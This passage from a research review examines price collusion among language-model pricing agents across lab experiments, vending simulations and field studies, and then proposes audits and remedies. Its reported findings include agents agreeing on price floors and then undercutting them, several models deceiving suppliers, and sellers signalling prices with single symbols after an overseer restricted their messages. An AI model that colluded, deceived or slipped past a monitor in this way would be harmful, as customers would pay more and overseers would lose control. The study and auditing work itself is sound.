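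Larger groups also take longer to reach agreement partly because the test for it is stricter. Every pair of sellers must keep their prices within 5 percent of each other, and five sellers form ten pairs, compared with one pair for two sellers. In one four-seller run, prices kept moving between about 1.58 and 1.65 even after the sellers had reached agreement. The agents in five-seller groups wrote more about the danger of being undercut, which suggests that real uncertainty also slowed agreement.

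No fixed number of sellers seems to guarantee competition. In the long Cournot experiment by Friedman and colleagues, groups of three students colluded much less than pairs, but Deshpande and Jacobson's five GPT-4 firms kept prices 12 to 32 percent above the Nash equilibrium price. Adding sellers beyond three did lower prices considerably in the only experiment that varied the number step by step in the standard pricing market.

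### Repeated Dutch auctions

Adding competitors had a similar effect in a different kind of market, the Dutch auction, where the price moves step by step until somebody accepts it. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, Tolety (2025) studied repeated auctions in which a platform posts payouts and language-model agents decide when to accept, without communicating with each other. Prices rose above the competitive level when there were few bidders and returned to it as the number of bidders grew.

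A simple version of such an auction shows the incentive. Suppose the payout starts low and rises to at most H, and each of n bidders has a cost of c. If everyone waits for H and chance decides who wins, each bidder earns (H − c)/n per auction on average. A bidder that accepts one step earlier wins for certain and earns almost H − c. If the others then compete all future profit away, waiting is worthwhile only if

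(H − c)/[n(1 − δ)] ≥ H − c, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the same condition as for price competition with identical products.

Tolety derives a threshold for the auctions in the study and reports that the agents' behaviour is consistent with it. Some agents coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, while others waited in line with the theoretical incentive. But behaviour that moves in the direction the theory predicts is not strong evidence for the theory. In the simple version above, bidders with a discount factor of 0.95 could collude in groups of up to 20. If patient bidders start competing in much smaller groups, the more likely cause is that they cannot coordinate on when to accept.

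### What messages add to a visible history

A visible history shows an agent what its rivals did, while messages let rivals say what they intend to do before anyone gives up profit. In Yao and colleagues' Cournot game, agent 1 had to produce less for a round to invite its rival to cooperate, but a one-sentence message might have been enough. Messages also let sellers arrange to take turns or explain that a price cut was a mistake.

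However, messages do not change the gain from undercutting, and promises are not binding. *How much you talk matters* (Lee and Hoffman, 2025) tested how long agreements between people last. Groups of three competed for 20 rounds, and the lowest bid won. In the first ten rounds nobody could communicate, and every group fell to the zero-profit price. In the last ten, some groups could text before every round and others only before every second, third, fourth or fifth round. All the groups tried to raise prices after texting, but only those that could text before every round kept prices high and moved towards the joint optimum.

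*Bertrand_AI* (Lee, 2026) provides data from a version of this experiment with language models, in which 240 groups of three sellers played 30 rounds each. Half the groups combined Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each of the other groups had three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both types of group were tested at six communication frequencies, with 20 groups of each type per frequency. The files include every price and message, and a one-sentence reason for each price.

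No paper with the results appears to have come out yet, so it is not yet known from this dataset whether agents need to renew their agreements as people do. To find out, a researcher could compare prices just after a chat with prices in the following rounds without one. The comparison between mixed and identical groups will be harder to interpret, because if the mixed groups charge less, the cause could be either the mixture or the presence of Claude and GPT-4o. Telling which would require some groups of three Claude agents and others of three GPT-4o agents. The description also dates the simulations to March and April 2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.6 existed, so at least that detail must be wrong.

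### Sellers that talked, charged more and earned less

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* tested the effect of letting sellers send each other messages. Five buyers and five sellers traded a metal for 30 rounds, and each could trade one lot per round. A lot cost a seller 80 dollars and was worth 100 dollars to a buyer. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint. All the sellers could see current offers, recent offers and past trades. In the version with messages, each seller could also write to all the other sellers once per round.

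The researchers ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1. They also tested two kinds of pressure. In some sessions, a note from the chief executive warned sellers that management was scoring their average sale price and would decommission those without healthy margins. In others, the prompt warned against collusion and an overseer model read the messages. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, it limited all later messages to five characters.

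The table gives the average results. The last column is the estimated number of trades, calculated by dividing total profit by the average margin. At most 150 trades were possible.

| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | 86.24 | 365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 | 23 |
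| Messages, oversight and pressure | 96.16 | 450 | 28 |

Sellers that could exchange messages asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Their written plans also contained more signs of coordination, according to another model that rated the plans without seeing the messages. But the buyers were also language-model agents and could refuse to buy. The sellers seem to have lost nearly half their trades, so both sides missed profitable deals. The average profits are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 385 to 919 without messages and 381 to 521 with them.

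The study's competitive benchmark of 90 dollars is also uncertain, because any price between 80 and 100 lets all five buyers and five sellers trade. A price above 90 may therefore mean only that the sellers bargained harder. If the researchers added a sixth seller, competition would push the price down to 80, and a price well above that would be much better evidence of collusion.

Pressure from the chief executive had the largest effect on prices. The chief executive's message rewarded a high average price instead of high profit, so a seller could follow it by refusing to sell at low prices, without coordinating with anyone. Oversight lowered prices, but not when sellers were also under this pressure. After the overseer restricted their messages, some sellers sent single symbols such as an arrow, apparently to suggest where prices should go.

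The choice of model had a smaller effect. Trade prices averaged 91.44 dollars for GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, and 89.37 for groups of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers. Claude sellers were more willing to lower their price to get a trade. The mixed groups earned the most, at 638 dollars, but all these intervals overlap. In this part of the study, the buyers were a mix of both models, and GPT-4.1 sellers earned 603 dollars, compared with 451 in the table above. The mix of buyers may therefore have mattered about as much as whether the sellers could talk.

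### Agreements in plain words

A forum report, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, gives more vivid but weaker evidence. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message each other. The prompt asked each agent to maximise profit and did not suggest coordination, but sellers using models from all the major developers proposed minimum prices, and some arranged to take turns winning. For instance, one GPT-4o seller offered to ask 70 while another asked 71, and to let that seller win the next round.

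OpenAI's o3 model rated the games for illegal conduct on a scale of 0 to 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. These percentages are hard to interpret because o3 was also one of the models tested, and the report does not compare prices with a competitive benchmark. Some high scores were for a seller and a buyer agreeing on a price, which is ordinary bargaining unless it shuts out others. The prompt also described the agent as a mere execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have discouraged it from considering the law. The messages show that these models can propose a cartel without a hint, but not how often such a cartel raises prices.

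Messages do not always raise prices. Neves and Bussmann present runs in which Gemini agents with the prompt that encouraged exploration charged less with messages than without, in both English and Portuguese, though they conclude that communication strengthens collusive behaviour.

How much sellers can gain by talking depends on how well they already collude in silence. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) make this point about human cartels, measuring the gain as the profit an explicit agreement adds to tacit collusion. That gain need not be largest in markets with the fewest firms. In markets of three sellers, Keppo and colleagues' agents had already reached the joint optimum and had nothing to gain from messages, but in markets of five they had got only about a quarter of the way there. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared human price-setting markets of several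 sizes with and without communication, and the same design would suit language models.

An experiment could separate the effect of messages from the effect of seeing rivals' past prices by varying the two independently. If messages only help agents find a common price, sellers that can exchange messages but can't see past prices should raise their prices at first, then diverge as some undercut the others unnoticed. The experiment should also include a group with a message channel that never delivers anything. In Chupilkin's conflict game, attacks became less common before any agent had read a message, so the presence of a channel may itself change what agents do.

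## What the experiments say about deployed agents

In an experiment, the researcher decides what each agent sees. A firm that lets a language model set its prices has less control over what the model sees, because the market determines which of its rivals' actions are public. Before applying a laboratory result to a real market, one therefore has to work out which feedback regime the market resembles.

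### Feedback regimes in real markets

| Feedback regime | Real setting with similar feedback | What could change the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | Online shops that post their prices | Coupons and personal discounts hide what customers really pay |
| Aggregate history | A wholesale market with a single clearing price, or an industry price index | The market operator may later publish each firm's bids |
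| Own-results feedback | Sealed-bid tenders in which bidders learn only whether they won | The buyer may announce the winner and the winning bid |
| No history | A shop owner who asks a chatbot for a price in a new conversation each time | The owner may paste in rivals' current prices |

Posted prices are the closest match to the standard pricing experiments, but a shop's web page usually shows only today's price, so an agent sees its rivals' past prices only if someone has stored them. Rivals' sales and profits normally stay private, as they did in Fish and colleagues' market. Posted prices therefore let sellers monitor each other without showing them whose strategy earns the most, which an imitator needs to know. In the human experiments that Fiala and Suetens pooled, information about other players' past choices tended to help cooperation, while information about their earnings tended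 to harm it.

A price index reveals much less about any one seller's behavior than the clearing price does in a small Cournot game. If the index averages 50 sellers, a 10 percent price cut by one of them lowers it by only 0.2 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise.

An agent without memory can still react to its rivals if it can look up their current prices. It can match a price cut, for instance, although it cannot tell who cut first. Two sellers in the same market may also have different information, because only one pays for a record of competitors' prices.

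### How real markets differ from the experiments

Most of the pricing experiments have two to five sellers. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, prices fell once there were more than three sellers but stayed above the competitive level. Extending that trend to a marketplace with 50 sellers would be risky. However, if customers compare only the first few listings, there may be far fewer real competitors than sellers on the site.

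Demand and costs also change. If prices are visible, a seller doesn't have to infer a rival's price cut from its own weak sales, but the reason for the cut can still be unclear. A rival that has found a cheaper supplier may lower its price without trying to break any understanding between the sellers, and an agent that retaliates would start a price war by mistake.

Humans may have to approve prices before they take effect. Bichler and colleagues report that generative-AI vendors now offer blueprints for merchant agents that connect to a shop's catalogue, inventory and pricing systems. These agents can prepare price changes for an operator to approve. Approval delays retaliation, as infrequent calls to the model do, but the effect is small for patient firms. With four sellers in the logit market, grim trigger can sustain the joint optimum if the discount factor δ is at least 0.56. If rivals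 take k days to respond, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.56, where δ is now the daily discount factor. At an interest rate of 10 percent per year, undercutting would pay only if the response took about six years or more. If there is also a 1 percent chance each day that the arrangement ends for some other reason, undercutting would pay once the delay reached about two months.

The approver's judgement probably matters more than the delay. A manager who accepts price increases but questions every cut could keep prices high even if the agent usually proposed competitive ones. No pricing experiment with language models seems to have included such a manager.

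Sellers also update their prices at different speeds, partly because calling a language model costs more than running a simple algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites Brown and MacKay (2023), who found that prices rise for all sellers when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology. This can happen without collusion, through price leadership. If one of two sellers in the logit market reprices every week and the other every hour, the slow seller can lead, as the patient agent could in Keppo and colleagues' mixed pairs. The slow seller then earns 0.24 per potential customer and the fast one 0.30, compared with 0.22 each at the Nash equilibrium.

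High prices attract new sellers, but the experiments usually keep the same sellers throughout. Suppose two sellers charge 1.925, the price that maximizes their joint profit, when a third enters with a similar product. The entrant's best price is about 1.59, which earns it 0.34 per potential customer, about as much as each of the others earned before. If the first two keep their price, their profits fall to 0.14 each. They would have to include the entrant in a new arrangement or compete with it.

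Customers may use agents too. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, sellers that asked for higher prices lost many trades because the buying agents could refuse to buy. Buying agents might also compare products more carefully than people do and care less about brands, which corresponds to a lower μ in the two-seller logit market. Reducing μ from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the Nash price from 1.47 to 1.20, but the joint-optimum price only from 1.93 to 1.87, so careful buyers would benefit more from competition than today's customers do. The critical discount factor stays at about 0.4, so sellers would not need more patience to collude.

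### Language models that set real prices

No field study appears to have examined how language-model pricing affects competition between firms. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such deployments were too recent to have generated large-scale public data. The available evidence consists mainly of company announcements and small trials.

Keppo and colleagues report that Delta announced it was using generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Fish and colleagues also list Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace. Generative AI is a broader category than language models, so these reports do not establish that a language model chooses the final price. They also do not compare prices before and after adoption.

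Xianyu also differs from the laboratory markets in that someone who sells a used coat once has no long-run relationship with rival sellers and so little reason to fear retaliation. If many sellers followed the same pricing tool, the greater concern would be the shared recommendations that Cao and Hu analysed.

In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses, let Claude 3.7 Sonnet set prices for a small vending machine in Anthropic's office. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, the prompt told the agent to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could also take notes, search the web and talk to customers on Slack.

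Anthropic reports that the shop lost money and that employees goaded the agent into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. In the pricing experiments, a formula determines demand, so no customer can talk an agent into a discount.

The trials have since expanded. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that AI-run stores and cafes had followed by June 2026. An office vending machine has few direct competitors, so these trials are better evidence of whether agents can run a shop than of whether they collude.

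In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The listed businesses have made few sales so far. For example, one selling funeral programmes has made two sales and lost $503, and another with a Santa theme has made four and lost $177. The businesses sell different things, so they don't compete for the same customers.

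### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, also by Andon Labs, puts agents in direct competition, but only in simulation. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as possible. The agents can contact each other, so any price agreement they make is explicit collusion.

Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for 1.50 dollars a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than 2.15, and when the others agreed, it lowered its own price to 2.14. The agreement had not removed the incentive to undercut. If every customer bought from the cheapest machine, the cut would triple GPT-5.6 Sol's sales from a third of the market to all of it, while reducing its margin from 65 cents to 64.

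Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing products between sellers.

In the newest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), the three models in the title played four games without colluding. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and ended with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Although the three models did not collude, they all deceived their suppliers.

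There were only four games, and Opus 5.5 faced different opponents from Opus 5, so the change may not be due to the model alone. Progress between versions can also reverse. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better behaved than earlier Claude models, but Fable 5 as a step back towards them.

Counting cartels also does not measure how much customers pay. Agents could keep prices high without an agreement, or agree on a price floor and immediately undercut it. To detect tacit collusion, an experimenter would have to compare simulated prices with a competitive benchmark. Each game covers one simulated year, so agents that know when it ends have less reason to keep an agreement than real firms without a fixed end date.

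The Arena report also gives running costs for the single-player version of the simulation. A year of calls to GPT-6 Sol cost $104, less than 1 percent of the model's average final balance of $14,428. A year of calls to Opus 5.5 cost $476, or about 5 percent of its balance of $9,235. The choice of model could therefore affect how often a small business finds it worthwhile to update prices.

### Field evidence from older pricing software

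Studies of older pricing software are the closest guide to what might happen in real markets. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that German petrol stations' margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

If the software had only helped each station estimate its own demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. The result therefore suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered, as it would under tacit collusion, but it does not show how the programs kept margins up. Firms may also have adopted the software where margins were about to rise for other reasons, which any study of voluntary adoption has to rule out.

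The German result shows that it mattered whether a station's rival had also adopted pricing software. Keppo and colleagues take this as a sign that coordination may require similar algorithms, but two stations with pricing software may use different programs, so the result doesn't establish whether different programs can collude.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites a 2022 study in which Musolff documented repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

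Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, studied a much wider range of firms but could not directly observe which ones used AI to set prices, so they inferred it from online job postings that listed AI pricing skills. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* explains this method. The data begin in 2010, long before firms could use today's language models.

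Firms that adopted AI pricing grew faster and increased their markups more. According to the Kansas City Fed, a one-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's pricing jobs that involve AI predicts cumulative growth of more than 1 percent in sales, nearly 3 percent in employment and 0.3 percent in markups. These are correlations, and firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt AI pricing.

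Adams and colleagues show that a model of a monopolist can explain higher markups after a firm adopts AI pricing. The firm doesn't know its demand exactly and invests in AI pricing to learn more about it. Since a monopolist has nobody to collude with, higher markups after adoption are not enough to demonstrate collusion.

A field study of language models would need records of when each firm let a model set its prices and what information the model received. It would also need to compare markets where one rival adopted a model with markets where all did. The dates matter because a firm may switch to a new model or prompt without changing anything its customers can see.

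### Four sellers and two models

Suppose four sellers offer similar headphones on one marketplace, where each can see the others' prices. Two use Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two use DeepSeek's Flash model. They reprice once a day and never communicate. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests this combination of models in the standard logit market, along with others that include Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano. It uses the lowest available reasoning setting for each model and runs every combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

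Each seller earns 0.08 when all four charge the Nash price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all four charge the joint-optimum price of 2.05. Each has an incentive to undercut the joint-optimum price, because a seller that charges 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34.

Next, consider how each model behaves with copies of itself.

| Model used by all four sellers | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
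| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the joint optimum, which hurt both sellers and customers, so its result does not mean that it competed. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, agents based on the same model mostly charged the competitive price. The two studies differed in the number of sellers and the allowed prices, among other things, so knowing which model a seller uses is not enough to predict its prices.

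The single-model results for Gemini and DeepSeek average to a profit gain of 48 percent. The gain in a market that mixes the two is probably higher, because mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than the single-model markets of the models they combined. In those mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest price, while its partners charged a few cents less.

If the Gemini sellers charged 1.70 and the DeepSeek sellers 1.65 (illustrative prices, not experimental results), each Gemini seller would earn 0.148 and each DeepSeek seller 0.167, or 13 percent more. The profit gain would be about 64 percent, and customers would pay about 26 percent more than at the Nash equilibrium.

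The Gemini sellers earn less than their rivals but still 81 percent more than at Nash, so they can tolerate being slightly undercut. This fits the experiment, where they responded to a new undercut in a settled market only about one time in five. The high prices may therefore depend more on Gemini's price leadership than on any threat of punishment.

A market's outcome depends on which models the sellers use. If two of the four sellers used GPT-5 nano, the market would probably not converge, since no mixture with two GPT sellers did. When each of the four sellers used a different model, the market was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

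| Expectation for two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers | Confidence in the simulated market | Confidence in a real marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stay above the competitive level | High | Moderate |
| The DeepSeek sellers earn more than the Gemini sellers | Fairly high | Low |
| Prices settle down | Fairly high | Low |
| The profit gain is about 64 percent | Low | Very low |

The first expectation is the most likely to hold for deployed agents because several studies with different models and prompts support it. Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in a quantity market, where pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. The German petrol stations are evidence that pricing programs can raise margins outside a laboratory,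 although they used an older kind of program.

Confidence is only moderate for a real marketplace, because a new seller, a human approver or a competitor using ordinary repricing software could each push prices down. The other expectations depend on details such as which model opens with the higher price. A provider can change these details by releasing a new version, and sellers can change them by editing a prompt.

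## Auditing agents and reducing collusion

A new model version or an edited prompt can change how an agent sets prices, so a firm or competition authority auditing an agent needs a test it can repeat after every change. The auditor can put the agent in a simulated market, vary one condition at a time and compare the prices. The test should use the firm's whole set-up, including its model version, prompt, memory and data feed, because each can affect the outcome.

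### A behavioural audit

1. Calculate the benchmarks. The auditor needs the Nash and joint-optimum prices for the actual number of sellers, their costs and their demand. Demand in a real market is an estimate, so the auditor should calculate both prices for a range of plausible values. If the agent's price is above Nash for only some of them, the result is inconclusive.
2. Run self-play and mixed play. The agent should meet a copy of itself, the models its rivals are likely to use, and a program that always charges the Nash price. An agent that charges much more than the best reply to the fixed program is a poor optimiser, so its high prices elsewhere are weak evidence of collusion. If it prices high only against agents that can adapt, strategy is a likelier cause.
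3. Hide and reveal rival data. The auditor compares runs in which the agent sees its rivals' prices at once, after a delay, or never. If prices fall towards Nash without the data, the high prices probably depended on watching rivals. If they fall well below Nash, the agent may simply price badly without it.
4. Force one price cut. Once prices have settled, the auditor overrides one agent's price for a single period and records what follows. A reward-punishment strategy predicts that the rival will cut its price too and later return to the old one. A slide to Nash points to ordinary best replies. If the rival doesn't react, its high price probably comes from caution or habit, and a real competitor could undercut it.
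5. Reword the prompt. The auditor paraphrases the prompt and removes one sentence at a time. A large change in price shows that the wording matters, and that a good result covers only the prompt tested.
6. Repeat each condition in enough independent runs to calculate a confidence interval for the average price.

In step 4, the auditor should also calculate whether the price cut was profitable. Suppose two sellers in the standard logit market, with 100 potential customers, both charge 1.925 and earn 33.75 each. The auditor lowers the first seller's price to 1.66 for one period, and that seller earns 41.2, a gain of about 7.4. If both sellers then charge the Nash price for one period before returning to 1.925, the first seller loses about 11.5, more than it gained. If the rival instead drops only to 1.87 for one period, the first seller loses about 2.8, so the cut is profitable. Such a mild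 reaction cannot deter undercutting, although the agents may still expect a harsher one.

An auditor cannot replace this step with a regression of each price on the rival's last price. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the same two prompts and 21 runs for each. With the exploratory prompt, 29 percent of runs ended above the Nash price, compared with 76 percent for the profit-oriented prompt. Yet the exploratory agents responded about twice as strongly to their rival's last price, with a coefficient of 0.165 compared with 0.077. An auditor who treated a strong response as a sign of collusion would therefore have suspected the agents that ended above the Nash price less often.

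The number of runs determines what the auditor can conclude. If the average price varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, seven runs give a 95 percent interval of about ±0.09 and 20 runs give about ±0.05. An observed average of 1.55 is therefore compatible with the Nash price of 1.473 after seven runs, but not after 20. More runs need not be expensive, since Garra's whole study cost about 100 dollars in model calls.

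### Why reading the prompt is not enough

A prompt can lead to anticompetitive results without mentioning competitors. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025), two firms run by Google's Gemini chose how much of two products to make. They split the market completely after two rounds when the prompt asked for efficient decisions, but took five rounds to specialise partially when it urged them to dominate the market and use aggressive tactics. Jain and Kiran describe only one ten-round game per prompt, so the difference could be due to chance. Even so, someone checking the prompts for suspicious instructions would probably have flagged the aggressive one and approved the one that asked for efficiency.

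The same prompt also affects models differently. With the exploratory prompt, GPT-4 charged 1.69 on average in Fish and colleagues' experiment, well above the Nash price, while DeepSeek-V3.1 charged 1.40 in Garra's, below the Nash price. The prompt's fixed text also omits the agent's notes and its rivals' behavior. Disclosing prompts is still useful for finding explicit instructions, such as an order to match every rival's price increase. Jain and Kiran propose requiring disclosure alongside simulation tests with differently worded prompts.

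### Auditing from sales data

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test that an authority can run on a seller's records without access to its agent. The test estimates calibrated regret, which is similar to swap regret. A seller that keeps missing profitable price changes fails, whether it is colluding or just pricing badly. The researchers accept this because a seller can always switch to a good pricing algorithm that can pass.

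The original test worked only if the seller charged every possible price with some probability, since this shows what other prices would have earned. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove that condition by making worst-case assumptions about prices the seller never tried. They also suggest estimating the seller's price distribution from the prices it charged within a short period. This works if the algorithm changes slowly, but a language model can change its strategy suddenly.

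Sellers can pass the test by overstating their costs. In the logit market, two sellers that charge 1.925 have high regret at their true cost of 1. But if the authority believed that each unit cost them 1.53, 1.925 would be the Nash price and both would pass. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learning sellers, and concluded that the authority must first establish which costs are reasonable in the industry.

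### Limiting data on rivals

An agent that cannot see a rival's price cut has difficulty punishing it. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, hiding the rival's prices from one of two agents lowered prices, but not to the Nash level.

Hiding data can also harm legitimate competition. A seller that does not know its rival charges 1.70 cannot tell that 1.65 would win over customers, and a new seller has no guide to what customers will pay. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which restricting firms' data on consumers harmed those consumers when the firms competed. Some data is useful for both collusion and legitimate competition. Rental records, for instance, show what other landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay. Human participants in experimental Cournot markets also often competed harder when they could see their rivals' profits.

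An authority can reduce this harm by restricting only private information, such as a rival's planned prices or the rents in its signed leases, and leaving posted prices alone. Customers need posted prices to compare sellers, and sellers need them to undercut each other. But such a rule would not have changed the results of the standard pricing experiments, in which agents reached high prices by watching only posted prices. Keppo and colleagues say their result supports restrictions on shared private data, but they hid a rival's past prices, which many real shops publish.

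### Telling agents not to collude

Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, and Garra tested one that told agents an antitrust regulator monitored the market and might intervene against sustained supracompetitive pricing. Another condition deducted a penalty from profits, and a third added a third seller. Each combination of prompt and condition had seven runs of 300 periods, and the table gives average prices over the last 50 periods.

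| Condition | Profit-oriented prompt | Exploratory prompt | Nash price | Profit-oriented runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty deducted from profit | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 | 0 of 7 |

With the warning, the profit-oriented agents fell from 57 to 24 percent of the way from Nash to the joint optimum. The difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant, but the average gap was still 0.13, and seven runs are too few to conclude that it had disappeared.

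Other studies have found both weaker and stronger effects. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents in Lin and colleagues' two-product market a written ban on collusion. Across 90 runs with six combinations of models, the ban produced no reliable improvement. By contrast, Keppo and colleagues' instruction pushed GPT-5-mini's prices almost down to cost. When one of the two agents could not see its rival's prices, the same instruction led to an average price of 1.44, close to the Nash equilibrium price.

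An authority therefore cannot assume that an instruction will work on a model it has not been tested on. The firm also controls the prompt and may earn less if its agent obeys, so it has a reason to drop the instruction after an inspection. Keppo and colleagues consider monitoring and verification impractical at present.

### Changing the interface and the mix of models

A firm can also give its agent summaries instead of raw histories and have it revise prices less often. In Bichler and colleagues' logit market, combining these two changes with hiding rivals' prices brought prices close to the Nash level. However, an agent that revises its prices only every 50 periods can take up to 50 periods to respond to a drop in its costs, so customers may wait longer for a lower price.

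Using different kinds of algorithm is meant to make it harder for agents to understand each other's signals. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities encourage firms to do this, and that merger reviews consider whether a merger would give competing pricing systems the same objectives. The evidence is better for mixing language models with other kinds of program than for mixing language models with each other. Pairing a larger and a smaller model barely changed prices, and some markets that mixed models from different companies were more collusive than markets that used only one of those models. Diversity may also require a firm to use software that suits it less well, so a general rule requiring it would be hard to justify on this evidence.

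### Fines and other changes to payoffs

A fine deters collusion if its expected cost is at least as large as the gain. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this as

pS ≥ π_C − π_N,

where p is the probability that evidence leads to a sanction, S is the loss from the sanction, and π_C and π_N are the profits per round from colluding and from Nash play. In Lin and colleagues' market, full market division earns each firm 1,800 per round and the Nash equilibrium 1,444, a difference of 356. If the authority detects one case in four, the sanction must cost at least 1,424, almost a full round's Nash profit.

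In one experiment, a program checked each round's outputs and prices for signs of market division. It gave suspected firms a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, and offered them ways to return to good standing. The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50 to 5.6 percent. The average collusion score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell less sharply, from 3.1 to 1.8, so some market division remained.

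These numbers may overstate the benefit to customers. Both the sanctions and the score depended on signs of market division, so a firm could avoid both by making some of each product while still holding back total output. The agents also received a notice about their status every round, so part of the effect could come from these reminders rather than the fines.

Garra's penalty was less visible to the agents, who did not know about it and saw only their reduced profit. The simulation estimated a probability of detection, which rose when average prices stayed well above the Nash equilibrium level for 25 periods. It multiplied this probability by the seller's accumulated overcharges and deducted the result from the seller's profit.

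Garra's formula leaves some collusion profitable. If both sellers charged 1.65, each would keep about 27 per period after the penalty, more than the 22 they would earn at the Nash equilibrium. If they held their price at the joint optimum, each would keep only about 17. The profit-oriented agents charged 1.51 on average, so they did not find the 1.65 price. More capable agents might, and the penalty would then lower prices, but not to the competitive level.

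The third seller had the largest effect, although it set its prices at random between 1.43 and 1.52 and never tried to undercut anyone. An authority cannot easily copy this remedy, because the remedy requires a real business with products to sell. Prices also fell below the new Nash level, which suggests that the agents overreacted to the extra competitor.

### A penalty on the wrong choice

*Will Regulation Break the Algorithmic Cartel?* (Stanomir, Badiu and Chicu, 2026) reports that regulation can break up collusion, but its simulation does not support this because the "antitrust" penalty applied to price cuts. Four models played 1,000 rounds, choosing in each between a cooperative option that supported market stability and an aggressive one that cut prices. In the final phase, a model lost five points whenever it chose the aggressive option.

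| Model | Cooperative choices in the first phase | Cooperative choices with the penalty | Average points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 91% | −4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3% | 66% | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 28.3% | 17% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.7% | 15.5% | 3.2 |

The penalty applied to price cuts, which antitrust law is supposed to protect. GPT-4o mini and Claude responded by cutting prices less often, the opposite of what a regulator would want. Three of the four models almost never cooperated in the first phase, despite the paper's claim that unregulated agents naturally converge on tacit collusion. The payoffs also changed in two other ways between the first phase and the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

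Even if a flat penalty targeted the right choice, it would reveal little about enforcement, because it changes the game's payoffs. If each headphone seller lost 5 dollars a day for charging the high price, they would earn 5 dollars each when both charged it, less than the 6 they earn when both charge the low price. They would have nothing to gain from colluding, so low prices would show only that the agents could tell which payoff was larger.

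Real fines are uncertain, often arrive years later, and require proof of an offence. The firm, not the agent, pays them. An agent that sees only daily sales and profits has no reason to respond to them unless the firm includes the risk of a fine in the agent's instructions or profit record.

### What competition law covers

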